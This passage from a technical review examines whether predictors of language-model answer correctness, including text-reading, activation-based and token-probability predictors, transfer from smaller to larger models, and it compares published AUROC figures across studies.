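Some of this advantage comes from more training. The general predictor had eight times as many graded answers as each separate one, and when both kinds were trained until they stopped improving, its lead on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.033 to 0.018. But the extra answers were useful even though they came from other models. With only the question as input, adding the other seven models' labels raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.735 to 0.781, as we would expect if different models find the same questions difficult. The predictor's prompt also named the model that had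 answered, but removing the name hardly changed the ranking. In the version given only the chosen letter, AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847.

The most important test of transfer was on Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, two models whose answers were not used in training. In the table, "asking the target" means asking the model that wrote an answer whether that answer is correct and taking the probability of "yes", without any training.

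| AUROC on MMLU | Phi-3-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General predictor, no labels from the target | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| Predictor trained on the target's labels | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Asking the target | 0.643 | 0.861 |
| Transfer loss | −0.023 | −0.001 |
| Transfer gain over asking the target | 0.233 | 0.016 |

There is no transfer loss in either case, and for Phi-3-mini the transferred predictor is clearly better than one trained on the model's own labels. The Qwen3-32B column is more relevant because that model is the larger sibling of Qwen3-8B, which was both the reader and one of the source models. But the source models also included one with 32 billion parameters and two with 70 billion or more, so neither held-out model was larger than all of them. The result therefore shows that a predictor trained on a mixture of sizes works on a new model within that range. It is much weaker evidence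 for an operator whose grades all come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

The gain for Qwen3-32B is also small. Asking the model itself avoids training a predictor and scored only 0.016 lower in ranking than the transferred predictor, although its probabilities were less accurate. A predictor trained on Qwen3-32B's own labels was no better than the transferred one.

### Larger models' answers are harder to judge

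The Qwen2.5 models can be compared across sizes within one family, using the same reader and questions. The table gives the AUROCs that Xiao and colleagues report with Qwen3-8B as the reader.

| Model that answered | MMLU, own labels | MMLU, eight models' labels | TriviaQA, own labels | TriviaQA, eight models' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.912 | 0.944 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.848 | 0.878 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
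| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.865 | 0.912 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.776 | 0.840 | 0.861 | 0.891 |

Every column falls from top to bottom. This is a decline in the upper bound that transfer is measured against, not transfer loss, because each predictor was trained on labels from the model it judged. An 8-billion-parameter reader can detect many of the 3-billion model's mistakes because it has learned the right answers. The 72-billion model gets most of those questions right, and its remaining mistakes are more often on questions where the reader hasn't learned the answer either. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a smaller reader also gives low confidence to a larger model's true statements when it has no way to confirm them.

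The researchers who trained the general predictor also tested three sizes of Gemma 3 in every pairing of writer (the model that answers) and reader (the model that judges the answers). The figures are the percentage of answers that each reader correctly classed as right or wrong after training on labels from the writer.

| Model that answered | Reader: 4B | Reader: 12B | Reader: 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
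| Gemma-3-4B | 68.7 | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.2 | 79.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.4 | 81.2 | 82.5 |

The 4-billion-parameter reader's 79.4% accuracy on the largest model is only slightly above the base rate. Gemma-3-27B is right on 78.8% of MMLU questions, so calling every answer right would have done almost as well. Classification accuracy is a crude measure when most answers are right, though, and this reader may rank the answers better than the figure suggests. Going from the 4-billion to the 27-billion reader helps with every writer, especially the smallest. Gemma-3-4B is the worst of the three at judging its own answers.

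A strong model can judge another model's answers well without being trained to. Xiao and colleagues used only a prompt to have five models judge one another's answers, and Qwen3-8B was the best judge for all five, with AUROCs from 0.794 to 0.844. On Gemma-3-4B's answers, Qwen3-8B scored 0.822, while Gemma-3-4B itself scored 0.587. Prompting a strong judge is therefore a tougher label-free baseline than the target's own confidence, and a transferred predictor that beats only the target's confidence may still be worse than a newer model with a prompt.

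### Does a model judge its own answers best?

If models had private knowledge of their own correctness, a separate model judging their answers would always lack some relevant information. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the view that models are best at evaluating their own answers to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). However, Kadavath and colleagues' test for self-knowledge gave a weaker result than that.

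One experiment trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, each to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. The models had the same architecture but different training text. On TriviaQA, 650 questions were answered correctly only by A and 826 only by B. A's confidence averaged 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's confidence averaged 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Each model was therefore more confident on the questions that only it got right, but by only about six percentage points.

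Kadavath and colleagues then trained both models on both sets of labels. For A's labels, the predictors built on A and B had practically the same AUROC, 0.8633 and 0.8631. For B's labels, the one built on B was better, at 0.8717 against 0.8460. They called the results "mixed but encouraging". B may also be better at judging answers in general, since its predictor did about as well as A's on A's labels and better on B's.

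The way to separate the two explanations is to compare the model's own predictor with the other model's predictor for both sets of labels, and average the differences:

self-advantage = ½ [(A on A − B on A) + (B on B − A on B)],

where "B on A" is the AUROC of a predictor built on B for A's labels. If B is generally better by some fixed amount, that amount lowers the first difference and raises the second, so it cancels out. For Kadavath and colleagues' pair, the differences are 0.0002 and 0.0257, which gives a self-advantage of 0.013. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little self-knowledge about correctness, but the same calculation on their figures gives much the same answer.

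| Pair of models | Input | Self-advantage in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, 12 billion (Kadavath and colleagues) | Question | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (Xiao and colleagues) | Question | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B (Xiao and colleagues) | Question | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B (Xiao and colleagues) | Question | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (Xiao and colleagues) | Question and answer | −0.014 |
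| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B (Xiao and colleagues) | Question and answer | −0.017 |

Each row alone is weak evidence, because when Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B twice on its own labels with only the question as input, the two runs differed by 0.011. Together, the rows suggest a very small self-advantage before the answer is available and none afterwards. The two teams mostly disagree about how to describe a difference of about 0.01.

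When shown the answer, a model seems slightly worse at judging its own work than another model is. A plausible reason is that the gap or error in its knowledge that led to a wrong answer also leads it to rate that answer as correct, while another model has different gaps. The judge's general ability matters more here than whether it wrote the answer. Qwen2.5-72B reached an AUROC of 0.875 on Llama-3-70B's answers, while Llama-3-70B reached only 0.788 on its own.

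Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, give another reason why self-knowledge is hard to find. Models of similar size are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a predictor built on another model's activations can do well just by picking up that model's own chances of success. They trained question-only probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, always using the target's labels, and scored them only on questions that either the target or the other model got right, but not both. On these questions, probes on the target's own activations did better than probes on the other model's for factual questions, but not for mathematics.

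The advantage was still small. When Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3-32B to the comparison, it ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA, averaged over layers. They also report each difference as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, which implies that probes on the target's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.61 on these questions, even at the best layer. So where two models disagree, the state of either model before answering is very little help in predicting which one is right.

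This matters for the errors that only the larger model makes, which cause the most harm in transfer. Probing the larger model's activations at the end of the question would catch few of these errors. A predictor has to read the answer, and a separate model is at no disadvantage in doing so. Across the full sets of factual questions, probes on the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models predicted Qwen3-32B's correctness slightly better than probes on its own activations did, by 0.006 to 0.014, though they needed Qwen3-32B's labels.

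The evidence for other kinds of self-knowledge is better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help outsiders predict that behaviour more than explanations from another model do, even a stronger one. But predicting what a model will do differs from telling whether its answer is true, because a model could describe its own habits accurately without being able to tell that one of them leads to mistakes.

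### When the evidence is on the page

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) completely separated the reader from the writer. Its probe judges whether a response is supported by documents supplied with the question, so the reader doesn't need to have learned the facts beforehand. The reader processes the documents, the question and the finished response without generating anything. The probe averages one middle layer's activations over the words of the response, reduces the result to 512 numbers and applies the same kind of logistic formula as other linear probes.

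Rathmayr and colleagues trained a probe on 15,090 human-annotated responses from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used four other models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to read the responses. Across these four, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on new responses from the same six models. Asking the four models directly whether the response was supported gave only 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers used a single prompt that they hadn't tuned, so better prompting might narrow the gap.

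They then retrained the probe with one writer left out. In the strictest version, they also removed that writer's test questions from the other writers' training examples. The average change in AUROC was −0.003, and they estimated that leaving out a writer could lower AUROC by at most about 0.02. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on whose text it learned from, but weaker evidence that it transfers from small models to larger ones, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were still in the training set alongside the smaller Llamas when Llama-2-70B was left out. They also didn't train probes on the writers' own activations for comparison, so it is unknown how much using a separate reader lowers AUROC.

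The results also support the idea that larger models are harder to judge because the reader lacks knowledge. When the reader was given the evidence, its size hardly mattered, and a 3-billion-parameter reader scored only 0.015 lower than a 14-billion-parameter one. The size of the writer made no consistent difference. The 14-billion-parameter reader's probe scored 0.842 on responses from Llama-2-7B, 0.916 on those from the 13-billion version and 0.865 on those from the 70-billion version. It scored lower on GPT-4's responses, at 0.811, but that figure is uncertain because only 42 of the 450 test responses contained unsupported statements.

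In this setting, the predictor can't succeed just by recognizing hard questions. A probe on the last token before the response, when the reader has processed only the documents and the question, had an AUROC of about 0.52, whereas the question alone gave 0.735 on MMLU. So the signal comes from comparing the response with the documents, and that comparison works the same way whichever model wrote the response.

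Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, studied the finer task of finding the exact word where an unsupported passage begins. They report that a separate model reading the text could match or beat the model that wrote it, even when the reading model was smaller. However, one of their three test sets, the one for Mistral 7B, contains only 57 such starting points among almost 12,000 tokens, so a few lucky hits could decide a comparison there.

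The old grades still have to come from the same kind of task. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on at least 100,000 question-answering examples, graded for correctness and with no documents supplied. When checking responses against documents, these probes reached only 0.642 to 0.723. Other differences from the main probes explain part of the shortfall, but in the closest comparison available it was still 0.080 to 0.208. An operator who changes the model and starts supplying it with documents at the same time would lose far more from the change of task than Rathmayr and colleagues lost from changing the model that wrote the responses.

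## Does a predictor carry over unchanged if it reads the model's activations or token probabilities?

A predictor that uses text as input can keep processing that text with the same model after an upgrade, but one that uses the answering model's own activations or token probabilities can't. Once the operator switches to the 70-billion-parameter model, these inputs come from a different network and may no longer mean what they meant during training. A token probability of 0.9 means roughly the same thing in every model, but the meaning of the 1,500th number in a layer's activations differs between models.

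### From 8 to 32 billion parameters

The test closest to the operator's upgrade is still the failed transfer from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B by Dardini and Calegari. Their predictor, ActMap, starts from all the activations that the model computes while it writes an answer. Four steps reduce them to the same fixed size for every answer and model:

1. For each token, cut every layer's list of activations into 128 runs of neighbouring numbers and average each run. Qwen3-8B's lists have 4,096 numbers, so each run has 32.
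2. For every layer and each of the 128 averages, compute twelve statistics over the course of the answer, such as the mean over each quarter, the value at the last token, the standard deviation and the slope.
3. Average neighbouring layers until 32 rows are left.
4. Rescale each statistic's 32 × 128 grid to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

This gives 12 × 32 × 128 = 49,152 numbers, which a small neural network turns into a probability that the answer is correct. Dardini and Calegari trained this network on one model's graded answers and then applied it unchanged to another model or another set of questions. The third column below gives the average for predictors trained directly on the target.

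| Change after training | AUROC | Trained on the target | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B | 0.520 | 0.868 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-8B | 0.517 | 0.839 | 0.322 |
| Two models to a third from another developer | 0.510 | 0.825 | 0.315 |
| TriviaQA to NQ-Open, same model | 0.837 | 0.868 | 0.031 |

The predictor did little better than chance when it was moved to another model. It did just as badly between the two Qwen3 models, which share a family and a tokenizer, as it did between models from different developers.

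The larger model's activations are at least as informative as the smaller model's, but a predictor trained on the smaller model can't use the information in them. A predictor trained on Qwen3-32B did better than one trained on Qwen3-8B, mostly because its AUROC on maths problems was higher (0.870 compared with 0.791).

The predictor did transfer from one set of factual questions to another, scoring 0.837 on NQ-Open, but it scored only 0.617 when transferred from factual questions to maths. Even on NQ-Open, it beat the best label-free score by only 0.008. That score, RAUQ, summarises the model's attention and averaged 0.829.

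An operator who looked only at the failed predictor's scores would have no reason to worry, because they are mostly high or low. Half of the test answers were right, so when the ranking is close to random, about half are right at every level of confidence. The ECE for the transfer from 8 to 32 billion parameters was 0.366, so the typical confidence was about 0.37 away from 0.5, near 0.87 or 0.13.

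A predictor's probabilities can be miscalibrated even when the model stays the same. Dardini and Calegari resampled their test sets to match each model's natural accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) stayed between 0.02 and 0.09 where accuracy was 53% to 66%, close to the 50% used in training. Where accuracy was 23% or less, ECE rose to between 0.15 and 0.24, and adjusting the temperature didn't help, because a changed base rate needs a different correction.

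An operator with this kind of predictor would therefore have to grade new answers. On trivia questions, roughly 9,500 graded answers was the smallest number tested with which the predictor beat every label-free score. Other tasks may need fewer, since the predictor for Qwen3-32B reached 0.870 on maths with a training set about a tenth of the size of the full trivia set.

### The same information along different axes

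Suppose a network's activations hold only two quantities, the strength of its recall of a fact and the length of its answer. Network A stores recall first and length second, while Network B stores them in the opposite order.

| Answer | Label | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.9) |
| 2 | right | (0.8, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.8) |
| 3 | wrong | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.3) |
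| 4 | wrong | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |

A probe trained on network A puts all its weight on the first number and ranks the four answers perfectly. In network B the first number encodes length, so the same probe ranks the answers by length and orders only two of the four right–wrong pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. A probe trained on B would put its weight on the second number and reach an AUROC of 1. The transfer loss is therefore 0.5, even though both networks hold the same information.

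The axes needn't swap places completely. If B's axes are at an angle θ to A's, the old weights pick up recall multiplied by cos θ, plus some of the other quantity. Say that right and wrong answers differ in recall by two standard deviations, and that the other quantity varies just as much but has nothing to do with correctness. With normally distributed values,

AUROC = Φ(√2 · cos θ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. This gives 0.92 at 0°, 0.76 at 60° and 0.5 at 90°. Beyond 90°, the probe ranks answers backwards.

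Real activations have thousands of numbers, and two random directions in such a large space are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 numbers, cos θ is typically about ±1/√4,096, or ±0.016, which gives an AUROC of 0.49 or 0.51. So if the axes are arbitrary, transferred predictors should score very close to 0.5, which is what happened.

Ordinary training doesn't determine which axis of a model's activations holds which information. Training starts from random weights, and reordering the axes while rearranging the weights to match would leave the network's output unchanged. A shared tokenizer only means that the two models split text into the same tokens.

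The two-number example is also fairly close to ActMap. Logistic regression, a weighted sum passed through σ, scored 0.877 on the same maps, compared with 0.886 for the full neural network. The map's 32 rows have a comparable meaning in every model because they run from early to late layers, but its 128 columns don't, since each one averages whichever numbers happen to be neighbours.

A test by Dardini and Calegari gives some further support. When they shuffled the activation numbers before averaging them into columns, AUROC on Qwen3-8B's trivia answers fell from 0.886 to 0.713. They don't report whether they used the same shuffle for every answer or a new one each time. A single shuffle should have done little harm, because the original order is also arbitrary and replacing the averages with random mixtures of the numbers lowered AUROC by only 0.023. A new shuffle for each answer would explain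 the large drop, and would show directly that the predictor depends on each quantity staying in the same place. The test used only one model, though, so it is indirect evidence about transfer.

Because the axes are arbitrary in each network, it also makes sense that Obeso and colleagues' detectors performed almost as well on text from other models. Each detector still read activations from its own network, so the axes did not change.

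### Relations between activations

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the same failure across a wider range of models. Small neural networks trained on one model's raw activations had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on other models. Four established detectors that use activations or attention did no better, with average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.52 on eight target models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In that comparison, the training models always came from different families than the target.

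They also measured how much structure the models share. For each answer, they found the ten other answers with the most similar activations in one model and checked how many were also among the ten most similar in another. The overlap was 3% to 11%, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. If one model's activations were a rotated copy of the other's, the overlap would be complete. It is lower partly because the models wrote different answers, but the activations of real networks probably also differ by more than a rotation. This matters for methods that try to align two models' activations before transferring a predictor.

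Distances between activations don't depend on the axes. In the table above, answers 1 and 2 are 0.51 apart in both networks. Deng and colleagues used distances between tokens, layers and blocks of numbers to weight the activations, and the AUROC on new models rose to about 0.69–0.73. (The weighted result still contains raw activations, so the fact that distances survive a rotation can't be the whole explanation.)

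The full detector, CHORD, learns which relations to use. Each training step holds out one source model as a mock target and favours changes that also help on that model. Trained on five smaller Qwen and Ministral models, CHORD reached an average AUROC of 0.830 on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.737 for the best of six methods that need no training. So a detector based on activations can transfer unchanged to a larger model, even one from another family.

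CHORD needed both the mock targets and the learned relations. Its lead over the untrained methods shrank from 0.093 to 0.026 without the mock targets, and to 0.005 without the learned relations. An operator with grades for only one 8-billion-parameter model has no second source model to set aside as a mock target, so they may get a lead closer to 0.026. Deng and colleagues also labelled explicit refusals as truthful. If refusals were common, some of CHORD's success may come from recognising them, which is easier than telling right answers from wrong ones.

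### Probabilities use the same scale in every model

Different model families have different vocabularies, but sorting the token probabilities from highest to lowest makes them comparable. The first number is then always the probability of the most likely token. *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a predictor called LOS-Net. At each step, LOS-Net takes the 1,000 highest probabilities, plus the probability and rank of the token the model wrote. The sorted probabilities give more information than the top one alone. If the top token has probability 0.5, the rest could belong to one other token or be split among fifty tokens at 0.01 each. The entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 3.8 bits in the second.

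Token probabilities are informative for models of very different sizes. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) used only the 20 highest log-probabilities at each step, and its recipe worked for eight model families with 360 million to 70 billion parameters. The recipe's success across these sizes doesn't guarantee that a predictor trained at one size will work at another.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested how well LOS-Net transfers, without retraining, between three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It did better than chance on a new model's answers but didn't beat simple summaries of the token probabilities. Although token probabilities have the same scale in every model, the same pattern may go with different error rates, because how sharply a model concentrates its probabilities depends on its training as well as its knowledge.

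Brief further training on the target model's graded answers fixed this. The adapted LOS-Net beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 cases and beat a new LOS-Net with equally brief training in 16 of 18. Adapting the predictor saves computing time, but the operator still has to grade the target model's answers.

### Adding the identity of the tokens

LOS-Net ignores which tokens the probabilities belong to. Token identity matters because either word may be fine when a model splits its probability between "big" and "huge", but one is probably wrong when the split is between "big" and "small". *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) adds token identity in a predictor called GURI, which takes the ten most likely tokens at each step along with their probabilities.

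To make tokens comparable between models, GURI splits every candidate token with the same outside tokenizer. Each piece has a code of 3,072 random numbers, drawn once and kept fixed, and a token's code is the rescaled average of its pieces' codes. The directions of these codes are as arbitrary as those of activations, but they are the same for every model, so "Paris" has the same code whichever model it came from. Random codes did better than codes from a trained language model, even though the trained codes reflect the meaning of words.

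Goldshtein and colleagues tested two predictors, GURI and LOS-Net, by transferring them in both directions between each pair of Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. They used three question sets, for a total of 18 transfers. GURI beat the target model's own confidence in 17 transfers, while LOS-Net did so in only 7. GURI also beat the transferred LOS-Net in 17, and in five it beat a LOS-Net trained on the target model.

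GURI beat the target's confidence in all nine transfers from a smaller model to a larger one. The table shows each pair's average over the three question sets.

| AUROC | Llama 3B to Ministral 8B | Llama 3B to Gemma 12B | Ministral 8B to Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GURI, transferred | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| GURI, trained on the target | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LOS-Net, transferred | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
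| Target's own confidence | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Transfer loss of GURI | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Transfer gain of GURI | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The reported gains are probably too high, because the confidence baseline is unusually weak. Goldshtein and colleagues switched off the signal that ends an answer, so every response ran to 100 tokens, and any average over the response often includes a lot of irrelevant text after the answer. On TriviaQA, the target's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.67. A similar score, perplexity, reached 0.78 to 0.84 on the same question set in Dardini and Calegari's tests of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GURI's small-to-large transfers on TriviaQA scored 0.68 to 0.77. The models and grading rules differ, so these scores aren't directly comparable, but they give an operator little reason to assume that a transferred GURI would beat a plain average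 over properly ended answers.

Transfer also depended on keeping the same kind of question. On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, where the models had no supporting text, GURI averaged 0.82 when trained on the same model and question set it was tested on. Changing only the questions reduced this to 0.73, and changing only the model reduced it to 0.70. Changing both reduced it to 0.62, the same score as the target model's own confidence. GURI is therefore much less sensitive than ActMap to a change of model, but more sensitive to a change of questions. It may partly learn which kinds of answer tend to be wrong in a given question set.

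The transfer from Ministral to the smaller Llama on HotpotQA was the only one that didn't beat the target model's own confidence. It scored 0.50, and the reverse transfer scored 0.69. Goldshtein and colleagues ruled out missing token codes as the cause but found no other explanation. A predictor that transfers well on average across many model pairs may therefore still fail for a particular upgrade.

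### Probabilities from an outside model

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) presents a predictor that doesn't use the target model's probabilities. It marks individual words that the supplied documents don't support, using 33 numbers for each word. Twenty describe the text, such as whether the word appears in the document. Seven come from a model that checks whether the document supports or contradicts the sentence. The other six come from the token probabilities that TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, assigns to the finished text.

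A small recurrent network then combines the numbers along the response in both directions. Order matters because unsupported words come in runs. The next word is unsupported 90% of the time after an unsupported word, compared with 0.6% after a supported one. The recurrent network had an AUROC of 0.840, against 0.730 for logistic regression on one word at a time.

Itkin used responses from the same six models as Rathmayr and colleagues, training on five and testing on the sixth. The average AUROC was 0.808, a loss of about 0.03. AUROC was highest when LLaMA-2-70B was held out (0.829) and lowest when GPT-4 was (0.781). The training models for LLaMA-2-70B included the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, but also GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so this result doesn't isolate transfer from small models to larger ones.

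Using one outside model to compute the probabilities keeps their scale fixed, but the style of the model that wrote the response still affects them. Itkin compared unsupported and supported responses to the same query. TinyLlama's entropy was 0.295 higher for the unsupported response when different models had written the two, but only 0.090 higher when the same model had written both. Much of the apparent signal therefore came from differences in style between models. The contradiction scores, by contrast, still differed clearly when the same model had written both responses.

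### Small to large, and within one family

The table brings together the tests with a larger target model. For the nine GURI and LOS-Net transfers, it gives averages.

| Transfer | Input | Same family? | AUROC | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B (Dardini and Calegari) | Activations | Yes | 0.520 | 0.348 | about −0.27 |
| Best older detector, to Llama-3.3-70B (Deng and colleagues) | Activations | No | 0.523 | not reported | −0.214 |
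| CHORD, to Llama-3.3-70B (Deng and colleagues) | Relations between activations | No | 0.830 | not reported | 0.093 |
| LOS-Net, nine transfers (Goldshtein and colleagues) | Token probabilities | No | 0.575 | 0.160 | −0.043 |
| GURI, nine transfers (Goldshtein and colleagues) | Token probabilities and identities | No | 0.709 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Five models to LLaMA-2-70B (Itkin) | Text and outside models | Partly | 0.829 | about 0.01 | about 0.19 |

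The gain in the top row is based on the assumption that token entropy works as well on Qwen3-32B as on Qwen3-8B. The loss and gain for Itkin are rough because he reports the comparison scores only for all six models together and computes AUROC over words instead of whole answers.

None of these tests covers a predictor trained on one small model and applied unchanged to a larger one in the same family, which is the case that matters most to an operator whose predictor uses token probabilities. The nearest evidence comes from a different task. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also trained LOS-Net to detect whether a model's training data included a given book. Applied unchanged to other models, it beat the comparable methods in 10 of 12 cases, and it transferred particularly well between sizes of the same family, such as Llama 13B and 30B. But each book had the same label for every model. In error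 prediction, the label can change from "wrong" to "right" as the model grows, so a good result on books may not carry over.

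## Can the activations of two models be matched so that the predictor carries over?

A predictor trained on one model's activations fails on another because the two models store information along different axes. An operator with access to both models can try to work out how the axes correspond by running the same text through the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models and comparing the activations. They would then convert the larger model's activations into a form the old predictor can use. This takes some computing time, but nobody has to grade new answers.

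Matching activations corrects only the predictor's inputs. Its training labels still record the small model's mistakes, so even a perfect match would not help the predictor anticipate errors that only the larger model makes.

Researchers often report how much of a target-trained predictor's advantage over guessing is left after transfer:

share kept = (AUROC of the transferred predictor − 0.5) / (AUROC of the target-trained predictor − 0.5).

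If the transferred predictor scores 0.78 and the target-trained one 0.82, the share kept is 0.28/0.32, or about 88%.

### From 1,600 attention heads to 1,024

*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of moving a detector between two sizes of the same model, from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, on which it was trained, to LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. The detector estimates whether the document supplied with a request supports a given passage in a summary or an answer.

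The detector's inputs come from attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes its own attention weights, so one may put most of its weight on the document while another puts most on the current sentence. For every head and every token the model writes, Chuang and colleagues calculate the lookback ratio, which is the average attention on the supplied text divided by the sum of that average and the average attention on the answer so far. If the two averages are 0.001 and 0.003, the ratio is 0.001/0.004, or 0.25. The 7B model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 1,024 ratios per token. The detector averages each head's ratio over a passage and applies the usual logistic formula to those averages.

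OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the labels by marking unsupported passages in the 7B model's summaries of 1,000 news articles and answers to 2,655 questions. When people checked 70 of the summaries, they agreed with GPT-4o's verdict 97% of the time.

The 13B model has 40 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,600 ratios, and no obvious way to pair them with the 7B model's 1,024. Chuang and colleagues therefore ran both models on the same responses, all written by the 7B model, and used linear regression to reconstruct each of the 7B model's ratios from all 1,600 of the 13B model's:

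r_i (7B) ≈ c_i + m_i,1 · r_1 (13B) + … + m_i,1600 · r_1600 (13B).

The constants and about 1.6 million weights were fitted by ordinary least squares. The old detector was then given the reconstructed ratios as inputs. The table compares it with a detector trained on the 13B model's own ratios. "Marked passages" are wholly supported or wholly unsupported, and "windows" are eight-token stretches that may contain both supported and unsupported text.

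| Trained on → tested on | Marked passages: 13B-trained | Marked passages: 7B-trained | Loss | Windows: 13B-trained | Windows: 7B-trained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.105 | 0.604 | 0.588 | 0.016 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.061 | 0.608 | 0.605 | 0.003 |
| Questions → other questions | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.127 | 0.637 | 0.624 | 0.013 |

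On marked passages, the transferred detector kept 69% to 82% of the advantage over guessing. This is far better than the near-chance results for unmatched activations, but a loss of 0.06 to 0.13 is enough to cancel the lead that many trained predictors have over label-free scores. The losses on windows are much smaller, mainly because even the detector trained on the 13B model scored only 0.60 to 0.64 there. Windows are the realistic case, since nobody marks passages in advance in a live service.

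Chuang and colleagues say that a transferred predictor performs closer to one trained on the target when the task stays the same. Their figures don't support this, because the bottom row has the largest loss on marked passages.

The paper describes labels only for responses from the 7B model. The 13B scores therefore probably come from running the 13B model on the 7B model's text rather than on its own answers. If so, the table shows how well the regression matched the heads, but not whether the 13B model's own mistakes produce the same pattern of attention.

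Another of their experiments did use the 13B model's own writing. The model drafted eight continuations of eight tokens each, the transferred detector picked the best-scoring one, and the model carried on from there. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarize, this raised the share of fully supported summaries by 3.2 percentage points, from 52.9%. The same detector had raised the 7B model's share by 9.6 points, from 49.0%. A text classifier trained on about 731,000 examples to judge whether one text supports another brought the 13B model to 59.6%, so a text-only predictor would have served the operator better on this task.

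### Rotating one model's activations onto the other's

A regression with over a million free weights can stretch, squash or discard any part of the activations. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* tested a much stricter kind of map, which may only rotate or reflect them. The method has four steps:

1. Run 600 sentences from a set of Wikipedia-based reading exercises through both models. Record the activations at the last token, in the layer 60% of the way through each network.
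2. Subtract each model's average, leaving a list a_i from the source model and a list b_i from the target for every sentence i.
3. Find the rotation R that makes the total squared distance between R·a_i and b_i as small as possible. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The solution is to add up the products b_i·a_iᵀ into one matrix, factor it into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation (U, Σ and Vᵀ), and leave out the stretch: R = U·Vᵀ.
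4. Rotate the old probe's weights once, w_target = R·w_source, and use them on the target like any other probe.

The 600 sentences need no labels and are unrelated to the predictor's task. The models can have different widths, but 600 sentences can determine at most 599 directions, and the probe loses anything outside them.

The researchers tried this on all 30 ordered pairs of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from four families. The simplest probes, whose weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes, transferred best. On the first twelve pairs tested, they kept 86% to 99.5% of the advantage over guessing that a probe trained on the target model has, across four tasks. Telling true statements from false ones transferred worst, with an AUROC of 0.824 compared with 0.873 for a probe trained on the target. For detecting harmful requests, AUROC fell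 by less than 0.01.

Those tasks are easier to transfer than error prediction because their labels don't depend on the model. A false statement is false whichever model processes it. Even in the mathematics task, problems were labeled hard or easy by the test set's rating, not by whether the model had solved them.

One further task did have labels that depend on the model: predicting whether it would drop its answer to agree with the user. There, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the simple probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. The researchers traced the loss by changing the labels and the activations separately. These are the results for the simple probes on prompts where the user's opinion went against both models:

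| Probe | Activations | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-trained | Source | Source | 0.913 |
| Source-trained | Source | Target | 0.800 |
| Source-trained, rotated | Target | Target | 0.798 |
| Target-trained | Target | Target | 0.913 |

Almost all of the loss appears between the top two rows, while the probe is still applied to its original model. This loss comes from the models behaving differently, so no method of matching activations could recover it. The two models gave the same label on only 70% of these prompts, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.26. That is about the same as the agreement between Phi-3-mini and the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on reasoning questions (0.24), and much lower than that between the two DeepSeek V4 models on medical questions (0.67). Disagreement may therefore cause a smaller loss for an operator upgrading within a model family than it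 did in this experiment.

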